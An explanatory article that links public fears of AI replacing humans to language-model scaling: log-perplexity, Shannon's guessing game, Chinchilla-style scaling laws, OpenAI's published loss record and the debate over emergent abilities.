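# Fears that general-purpose AI will replace humans, and how they relate to the scale of language models

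## The fear of being replaced and the technical claim behind it

Many people expect general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI), software that can attempt almost any task a person can put into words, to replace humans. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that in June 2026, 71% of US adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years. The fear now centres on large language models, which are programs that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train to predict text.

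Jobs are only part of what people mean by replacement. The word covers four different losses, and someone can dread one of them and find another far-fetched:

- Loss of a job: a publisher stops paying a translator because a model now produces the translations.
- Loss of a role: a teacher keeps her post and her salary, but her pupils take their questions to a chatbot.
- Loss of standing as the most able minds: mathematicians go on working, but the hardest new theorems come from machines.
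- Displacement of humanity as a whole: AI systems run the economy and the armed forces, and no human decision can change what they do.

Economists who study jobs also use a weaker notion, exposure, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that a model could do or speed up. A highly exposed occupation does not necessarily lose jobs. Some people who build AI systems, though, worry about the fate of the whole species. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a question from the film *Contact* about how an alien civilisation survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself, and applies it to humanity's position with AI.

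The technical claim behind the fear of being replaced is that a program that predicts text well enough will gain general ability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives a current version of this claim. Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, grants that modern AI looks from a distance like a collection of techniques for particular skills, but argues that these techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of text.

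### What a language model does

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text before it. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), uses the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". A good model gives "blue" and "green" a high probability as the next word and "refrigerator" a very low one. To write, a program picks a next piece according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

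The pieces are tokens, usually words or parts of words. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has a fixed list of 100,278 tokens, and that a token averages 4.79 characters in ordinary web text.

The model calculates these probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters. "Model size" means the number of parameters. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, has 1.23 billion. Training sets their values. The training software takes a passage from the training data, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. It then repeats this with the next passage. The training data for Llama 3.2 1B contained as many as 9 trillion tokens. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, and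 researchers use "scale" to mean model size, amount of data and compute together.

This stage, known as pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given a question, a base model may well produce more questions, since exam papers list one question after another. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason and act, partly through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earned a good score. According to *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software, or harness, lets the model apply it.

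### Recall and generalisation

The simplest language models estimate probabilities just by counting how often words follow one another. Jurafsky and Martin give an example using 9,332 sentences that people put to a restaurant-advice system in Berkeley. The word "I" occurs 2,533 times, and "want" follows it 827 times, so the model gives "want" after "I" a probability of 827/2,533, or 0.33. The pair "lunch to" never occurs, so the model gives a probability of zero to any sentence containing it, including an ordinary request for lunch to go. More text only partly solves this problem, because people invent new sentences all the time. Jurafsky and Martin note that even the whole web is too small to give good counts for entire sentences.

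A model generalises when it does well on material that was not in its training data. Its score on the training data cannot measure this, because a program that had stored every passage word for word would get full marks by recall and might be useless on anything else. Researchers therefore test models on held-out text, which they keep out of training. If test sentences slip into the training data, the scores come out too high, which is known as data contamination. To guard against this, researchers can use private or recent text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested 13 of its base models on a fixed held-out set from its own codebase. Scheibner and colleagues included BBC news articles because the date stamps allow tests on articles that could not have contributed to a model's training.

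Real models do both, and a user can rarely tell from a single correct answer which of the two produced it. In a 2024 remark quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared pretraining to a closed-book exam in reciting arbitrary passages of the internet from their first few words. Models are very good at this, better than people. Karpathy thought it also explained why they are so large, since the training data mixes demonstrations of thinking with knowledge and a model has to absorb the two together.

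### Log-perplexity

The usual score for prediction is log-perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, given everything before it. Lower is better, and a model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would score 0. Researchers also call the quantity cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss.

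Take the sentence "The dog barked loudly", treat each word as one token, and suppose that a model gave them these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| dog | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| barked | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| loudly | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The right-hand column adds up to 6.91, and a quarter of that is 1.73, the log-perplexity. To turn it back into a probability, note that a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. The four probabilities multiply to 0.001, so minus the log-perplexity equals one quarter of ln 0.001, and

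e^(−1.73) = 0.001^(1/4) ≈ 0.18

This is the geometric mean of the four probabilities. For a text of any length, e to the minus log-perplexity is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens. The ordinary average here would be 0.24. The geometric mean is lower because very low probabilities, in this case the one for "dog", pull it down more. If the model gives even one actual token a probability of zero, the log-perplexity is infinite, as happens with "lunch to" in the counting model.

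Small changes in log-perplexity matter more than they seem to. If a better model assigned "barked" a probability of 0.80 and the other probabilities stayed the same, the log-perplexity would drop only from 1.73 to 1.61, but the geometric mean would rise from 0.18 to 0.20. Any fall of 0.1 in log-perplexity raises the geometric mean by about 10%, whatever the starting value.

The score has two weaknesses that affect everything built on it. First, it depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose another model splits "loudly" into "loud" and "ly" and gives the whole sentence the same probability of 0.001. Its total is still 6.91, but over five tokens its log-perplexity is 1.38. This looks like a large improvement, though the model predicts the sentence no better. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, propose a correction. Without one, scores are comparable only if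 they are for the same text and use the same set of tokens. Second, log-perplexity describes only the base model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, complains that it misses "at least half the picture", since post-training has such a large effect. To measure what finished models can do, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and sometimes combine many benchmarks into a single capability index.

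### Shannon's guessing game

The study of English as something to predict goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon produced imitation English from increasingly detailed statistics. The simplest sample was a string of letters drawn at random. The best used the frequencies with which one word follows another, and included runs such as "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". To produce it using only a book, Shannon picked a word, opened the book at another page, read until the word appeared, and copied down the word after it, then repeated the process with that new word. Shannon stopped there because the next stage would have taken an enormous amount of work. The procedure ignored the meaning of the words, which Shannon called irrelevant to the engineering problem.

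Three years later, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon turned from tables to experiments with people. A subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and was told the right letter after each miss. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the subject got 89 right. With no preceding letters, the best first guess, a space, is right about 18% of the time. A subject's first guess was right 60% of the time when the previous 14 letters were known, and 80% when 100 were known. From such results Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter, a bit being the information in one yes-or-no answer. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, the figure would be 4.7 bits. At 4.79 characters per token, one bit per letter corresponds to a log-perplexity of about 3.3, though the conversion is rough because Shannon's alphabet had no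 punctuation.

Shannon also saw that prediction and compression are the same skill. If every correctly guessed letter is replaced with a dash, an exact twin of the guesser could restore the original text, because the twin would make the same guesses and mistakes. A better guesser leaves less to send. Pachocki treats "predictor" and "compressor" as interchangeable for this reason. Pass (2026) has since proved a precise version in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*. A next-token predictor can be used to build a compressor that preserves the order of its inputs, and vice versa, with the errors of the two differing by at most 2. Scheibner and colleagues remark that developers now train language models essentially to succeed at Shannon's game.

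### Why prediction was thought to matter

Shannon credited the guessers' success to an enormous, mostly unconscious knowledge of words, idioms, clichés and grammar. That knowledge helps, but some predictions require more. If a medical note lists a fever, a stiff neck and pain in bright light, and then reads "The most likely diagnosis is", thousands of diseases could follow grammatically. To give "meningitis" a high probability, a program needs something inside it that connects symptoms with illnesses. In a proof, the next word depends on what the earlier lines have established. In a quarrel between two sisters over a missing ring, it may depend on which of them knows that the other has sold it. Modelling what the text is about therefore helps with prediction, and training pushes the parameters towards whatever helps. Human guessers seem to work in a similar way. *Experiments on predictability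 of word in context and information rate in natural language* reports that subjects could guess words only because the words made sense in their context.

The internet contains proofs, diagnoses and quarrels, so a language model's overall score at predicting the next word improves as it gets better at any of them. For this reason, *Intuitions on language models* (Wei, 2024) describes next-word prediction on large data as "massively multi-task learning".

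There is some evidence that distant context carries usable information. Scheibner and colleagues had four models play Shannon's game on web text and found that predictions kept improving slowly as the preceding text grew to around 10,000 characters, or several pages of a book. Spelling and grammar do not operate over such distances. When they trained their own model, it learned short-range patterns early and long-range ones much more gradually. This fits the idea that good prediction requires following a text's content, but does not establish it. They also suggest that a longer passage might only identify the topic and style more exactly. They calculate that, for this to explain the results, a known topic and style would have to leave less than half a bit of uncertainty per character, which is very little. Philosophers dispute whether a program that tracks a subject in this way understands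 it.

### From prediction to replacement

The reasoning that leads from here to the fear consists of four claims:

1. Larger models predict unseen text better.
2. Better prediction brings wider ability, including at tasks for which nobody trained the model.
3. A program with wide ability looks human to the people who deal with it.
4. People will use what looks human and is cheap in place of humans.

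GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2020, led many researchers to take seriously the idea that learning to predict text can produce other abilities. The essayist Gwern stressed that it could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams when given examples in the prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word. In a passage that Glenn Lockwood quotes, Amodei describes a "smooth, unyielding increase" in cognitive capabilities that has continued to the present even as the public mood has shifted.

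Each claim can fail while the others hold. Prediction could stop improving with size, for instance if developers ran out of useful text. It could also improve without making the model better at useful tasks. A model that memorised more licence notices and telephone numbers would have a lower log-perplexity on text full of them but be no better at diagnosis. A program might prove theorems but write letters that no one would take for a person's, while a far weaker one might pass for human in a short chat. An employer may keep a human because the law requires a signature, because clients want to talk to a person, or because checking the machine's work takes as long as doing it. If four claims each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of one another, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%.

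Even if computers could do all economically valuable work, the outcome for workers would remain open. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models such an economy. As computing power grows, the economy automates all work essential to growth but may leave some inessential work to humans alone. People might therefore still have jobs but lose a good deal else. Their wages would come to depend on what computing resources could earn in other uses.

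The four losses also depend on different parts of the reasoning. A machine that outdoes every mathematician ends the human claim to be the most able minds, even if it is very expensive to run and sounds nothing like a person. Whether translators keep their jobs, by contrast, depends heavily on price. Humanity would be displaced only if AI systems gained control over resources and institutions and people could not take it back, which none of the four claims covers.

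## How model size affects the prediction of unseen text

A larger language model predicts unseen text better than a smaller one if everything else stays the same. Researchers have measured this since 2019 in models with a few million to hundreds of billions of parameters. In practice, other factors rarely stay the same. A company that makes its model larger on a fixed budget has to train it on less text, and a better training method can let a much smaller model predict text as well as a larger one.

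### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the first scaling laws

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages during 2019, came in four sizes: 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. All four were trained on the same collection of web pages, so comparing them is a fair test of size. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford et al., 2019) reports their results on LAMBADA, a set of passages from novels with the last word missing. People can usually guess the word from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. Perplexity fell from 35 for the smallest model to 8.6 for the largest. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the right words, so that mean rose from about 3% to about 12%.

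OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict text, but the larger versions were also better at answering questions about a passage, translating and summarising. They still did most of these tasks badly. The largest model answered about 4% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with at most 1% for the smallest. The largest model also hadn't learned its training text as well as it could have, which suggested that even larger models would do better.

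In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted equations to such comparisons. They found that log-perplexity falls as a power law in model size, data and training compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Their exponent for model size was about 0.076, so each doubling of the parameters multiplied log-perplexity by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, as long as data did not run short. The shape of the network, such as its depth or width, made little difference.

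Four months later OpenAI described GPT-3, a set of eight models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest had more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, and prediction kept improving with size roughly as the equations implied.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. Larger models improved more with each token, so it seemed best to train a very large model on fairly little text and stop early. They calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Most developers roughly followed this advice. By early 2022 the largest conventional model had 530 billion parameters, but most large models were still trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

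### A formula for size and data

The advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. To the final losses they fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

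where L is the log-perplexity, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With the fitted constants it becomes

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The constant E, 1.69, estimates the score a perfect predictor would get. It is above zero because writers can often choose between several next tokens, so even someone who knew everything about English could not be sure which would come next. A perfect predictor would give the right tokens a geometric mean probability of e^(−1.69), or 18%. Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter corresponds to a score of about 3.3, almost twice E. The two figures come from different texts and counting methods, but they suggest that Shannon's guessers predicted considerably less well than is possible.

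The term A/N^a is the part of the prediction error that comes from having a limited number of parameters. Even with unlimited training, a small model cannot represent all the patterns in text. A developer needs 7.7 times as many parameters to halve this part of the error.

The last term, B/D^b, is the part of the prediction error that comes from limited training. The model is trained on only a sample of possible text, and the training software adjusts it only a limited number of times. Halving this term takes about 12 times as many training tokens.

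Training a language model takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. Calculating the probabilities takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. Total compute is therefore about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If compute is fixed, doubling the model's size means halving the amount of training text.

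Suppose a developer with a fixed compute budget makes the model 1% larger and the training text 1% shorter. The size term falls by about 0.34% and the data term rises by about 0.28%. The split between model size and text is best when these two changes cancel, which happens when 0.34 times the size term equals 0.28 times the data term. Because the exponents are close, the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes as budgets grow, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had fewer than two.

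Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and that of Kaplan and colleagues mainly to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the model is and which developers normally reduce over the course of training. The 2020 experiments used the same schedule for every model, regardless of the amount of text. A model's loss partway through a long schedule is worse than it would be if the schedule had been planned to end at that point, so training on less text looked less effective than it was. Many of the 2020 models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their explanation by training two models with the same budget of 10^21 operations. The model with 2.8 billion parameters predicted text better than the one with 4.7 billion, the size given by the older equations.

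### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind's largest language model at the time was Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues took the same compute and trained a model a quarter of the size, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Gopher the formula gives

1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99

and for Chinchilla

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

The smaller model's loss is 0.031 higher because of its size but 0.088 lower because of its training data. The geometric mean probability therefore rises from 13.6% to 14.4%. The next table adds GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia.

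| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.042 | 0.259 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Tripling the parameters between GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG bought almost nothing. The developers were short of training text and kept adding parameters.

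The real models behaved as the formula predicted. Chinchilla beat Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a collection of text from sources such as patents, court opinions and film subtitles. On Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was 7.16, compared with 7.75 for Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that some of this lead may come from memorisation, because Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text, which is more likely to include the test material. They also changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and separate tests on small models showed that this change helped too. Chinchilla's lead therefore cannot be attributed entirely to the split between size and data.

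Later researchers have corrected the constants. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from one of the published graphs, fitted the formula again, and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085 and exponents of 0.348 and 0.366. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had earlier fitted it to runs on another body of web text, with both exponents set equal, and found 0.353. The three fits give these predictions:

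| Fit | Gopher | Chinchilla | Gopher's text with unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.993 | 1.937 | 1.941 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.000 | 1.974 | 1.949 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 2.050 | 2.025 | 2.002 |

Chinchilla does better than Gopher in all three fits, though its lead in the two later ones is less than half as large as in the original. The last column varies more between fits. With the original constants, no model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla, whatever its size, but with either newer set, a large enough model could. Conclusions stronger than Chinchilla's lead over Gopher therefore depend on which constants are used.

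The formula is also less reliable far outside the range of the experiments. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to training runs that used less compute and used it to predict runs that used more, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that there is no accepted explanation of why log-perplexity should follow a power law. The scaling laws are patterns that researchers observed, and such patterns can stop holding without warning.

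### OpenAI's record since GPT-3.5

For several years the leading companies published few such measurements. In November 2026 Pachocki released the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on unseen code. The following figures come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Each probability is e raised to the power of minus the log-perplexity.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Geometric mean probability of the right token |
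|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

A rise from 40% to 47% compounds because it applies to every token. Over 100 tokens, a fall of 0.15 in log-perplexity makes the actual text e^15 (about 3 million) times more probable.

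These scores look much better than Chinchilla's 1.94 mainly because code is easier to predict than prose. Chinchilla needed 0.34 bits per byte for code from GitHub and 0.67 for ordinary web pages. The scores can only be meaningfully compared within OpenAI's own series.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the series. Cotra and Denain report that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means the average probability rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

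The acceleration is surprising because scaling laws imply that if compute grows by the same factor every year, each year's improvement is smaller than the last. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining distance to E, given the best split between model size and data. Something other than a steady increase in compute must have changed at OpenAI.

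Perhaps OpenAI had been doing unusually badly before. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2's base model scored hardly better than GPT-4's, which came out nearly three years earlier. OpenAI's products improved a great deal in that period, mostly through post-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to the forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, it is common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model code-named Spud followed around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied ideas it had stored up, and used computing capacity it already had. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" but does not insist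 that it is true.

If gw is right, the average over the whole period would be a fairer guide over the long run than the steep line. Loss fell from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026, or roughly 0.06 a year, which is nearly three times the slow rate and well under half the fast one. Figures from other companies could help settle the matter. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, who was lead author on the 2020 scaling laws paper and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that loss has fallen over time at both companies.

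### Doubts about the record

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, and reports that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. In a small test set, a few unusual files can shift the average. But all the models were tested on the same files, so an unrepresentative sample would probably affect them in similar ways. That makes the order of the models more trustworthy than the exact gaps between them.

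The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, also changed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a list of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o, from 2024, used one of about 200,000. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. A longer list tends to produce fewer and longer tokens, so without a correction the newer models would probably look worse than they are. This could explain part of the flat stretch after GPT-4, but a change made in 2024 seems unlikely to have caused a sudden improvement in February 2026.

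A more serious problem is that all the test text comes from one company's code, and models differ in what they are good at predicting. In the tests by Hoffmann and colleagues, Chinchilla predicted most parts of the Pile better than Jurassic-1, a 178-billion-parameter model from AI21 Labs. But Jurassic-1 was clearly better on chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system, at 0.86 bits per byte against 1.03, and on mathematics exercises. Testing only on chat logs would have given the wrong ranking for most other text. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) object to single scores for this reason and measure how well models fit 546 separate domains.

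OpenAI's test measures log-perplexity on code, which a developer can lower just by training on more code. Raschka lists the proportion of code in the training data among the things companies are still adjusting. Programming assistants became a large business between 2022 and 2026, so OpenAI had a strong reason to train on more code. Some of the fall in log-perplexity probably comes from the added code and would not appear on novels or medical notes. It is impossible to tell how much without scores on other kinds of text.

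The graph's horizontal axis also shows dates rather than model sizes. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on that axis. The graph is good evidence that OpenAI's models have become better at predicting code, but it provides very little evidence about whether size was the reason. One hint that size may have mattered is that GPT-4.5, which was larger than the models around it, stands out from the flat stretch and scored about the same as the much later GPT-5.5.

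### Why parameter count became a poor guide

The size of the best language model was public in 2020, but today the leading companies seldom publish the sizes of their models. Even a published figure can be ambiguous, because many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are used to process each token. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active at a time. That makes it almost six times the size of GPT-3 by total parameters, but a fifth of the size by active parameters.

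Developers now also consider the cost of running a model, not only how to get the lowest loss on a given training budget. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter leaves out this cost, which is higher for larger models and adds up when millions of people use them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers therefore train small models on far more text than this ratio implies. Llama 3.2 1B was trained on up to about 7,300 tokens per parameter.

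Better algorithms weaken the link further. Hobbyists compete in the NanoGPT speedrun to train a small model, originally the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Most records came from minor changes that saved a few per cent or less, but in October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. Its method gives the network hints based on counts of which words followed the same few words elsewhere, a partial return to the counting models used before neural networks. Nobody has shown that this would help a model thousands of times larger.

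Such improvements add up. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) lists a model of about 561 million parameters that took around three hours to train on eight graphics processors. It scores 0.258 on CORE, a combined benchmark, which is about the same as the largest GPT-2, a model with nearly three times as many parameters.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year for the most advanced models. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train this year would take about a sixth of that next year and a thirty-sixth the year after. The estimate is based on benchmark scores rather than log-perplexity, so it also includes progress that leaves the prediction of text unchanged.

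If the algorithms stay the same, prediction improves only slowly as compute increases. According to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, training with 10^26 operations, about 170 times as many as Gopher used, would lower the log-perplexity from Chinchilla's 1.94 to about 1.80. The geometric mean probability of the right token would rise from 14.4% to about 16.5%.

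## What better prediction shows about a model's abilities

Between GPT-4 and the model that began to produce major results in mathematics, the average probability that OpenAI's base models gave to the right token rose from 40% to 47%. That gain is not frightening in itself, and the fear that AI will replace humans depends on the idea that better prediction brings wider ability. Prediction and ability are closely correlated when ability is averaged over many tasks, but the correlation is much weaker for any single ability. Since 2024, developers have also made models far more capable with almost no improvement in prediction.

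### Compression and benchmark scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested the link on 31 public base models with 1.3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They measured how well the models predicted web pages, computer code from GitHub, and mathematics papers, using roughly 100 million characters of each. They chose the newest text they could get, so that the models would be less likely to recall it from training. They compared the results with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics.

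The models split text into tokens in different ways, so their log-perplexities were not comparable. Huang and colleagues used bits per character instead:

bits per character = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ p_N) / number of characters

Each p is again the probability of the actual next token. Splitting "loudly" into two tokens doesn't improve a model's result, because the word still has six characters. The result is also the size of the text after ideal compression, which is why the title mentions compression.

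Average benchmark scores fell almost on a straight line when plotted against bits per character. The correlation was −0.93 overall and between −0.93 and −0.96 within each of the three areas (−1 would be a perfect line). A typical model's overall score was about three percentage points off the line. The models came from many developers and had different designs, so the pattern is not limited to one family of models.

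The link between better text prediction and higher benchmark scores is still only a correlation. A company with more money and better data will probably build models that do better at both, whether or not one causes the other. Huang and colleagues also left out poorly trained models because their scores were too noisy, and a straight line can only describe the middle of the range. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, shows what happens at the two ends. Guessing gives a score of 25%. According to Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting their scores.

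A benchmark score can also rise without any general improvement in the model. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers added multiple-choice questions to a model's training data. The model's scores on exams like MMLU rose by more than 10 points, but its scores on ordinary factual questions did not change.

### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models themselves, which removed most of the differences between companies' models. They used the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same tokenizer and the same design, so the models differed only in size and how long they trained. The three main models had 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters. Du and colleagues tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion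 tokens of training.

Models with the same loss got the same scores, whatever their size. A small model trained for a long time did as well as a large one trained briefly, if they predicted text equally well. If this holds generally, extra parameters help because they lower the loss, and a developer who can lower it another way does not need them. Du and colleagues mention that Meta's LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters can beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU. Meta had trained it on more text, which was also better filtered.

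On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, the school word problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du and colleagues think difficulty explains the difference, since the other eight benchmarks have easier tasks, such as picking out the answer to a question about a given article. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer, so it cannot be compared with OpenAI's figures.

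Pachocki gives a similar list for OpenAI's own models. The fullest version outside the original post is in a Chinese news article, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026).

| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | What the models could do |
|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | Reason effectively in written steps, which led to OpenAI's later reasoning models |
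| Below 0.80 | Make major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| 0.76 | Solve mathematical problems that had been open for years |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | New abilities that nobody yet has a way to test |

This is weaker evidence than Du and colleagues' experiment. Post-training, the tools around the models and the computing power spent on each answer all changed over the same years, and any of them could have contributed. Pachocki also made the list after the abilities had appeared. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment on the graph: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

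The last row is a forecast, and its meaning depends on the lowest log-perplexity that any model could reach on this code, which nobody knows. The step from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed nearly half of the avoidable error if that floor were 0.60, but only a quarter if it were 0.30. Pachocki acknowledges this gap and suggests that small improvements close to the floor could bring large gains in ability.

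### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Nobody can predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the results of the smaller models. Wei and colleagues identified 137 examples, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute over emergence. If they are right, a company could train a larger model and find that it had unexpected abilities, including harmful ones.

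In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that researchers often create the jumps by how they score the tests. Many tests count an answer as right only if every token in it is right. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p¹⁰.

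| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A researcher who put 100 questions to the model in the second row would have a 55% chance of seeing no correct answers, and might well conclude that the model lacked the ability.

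The jump can still matter to the person using the model. A payment fails if one digit of the account number is wrong, so a program that copies 90% of digits correctly is useless for making payments, while one that copies 99.99% correctly may be fine. The reply undermines only the claim that nobody could have predicted the change, because someone who had measured accuracy token by token would have seen it coming.

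Du and colleagues tested this explanation on MMLU and C-Eval by replacing right-or-wrong marking with two gradual measures. One was the probability the model gave to the right option. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. Both measures also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2, so right-or-wrong marking cannot be the whole explanation.

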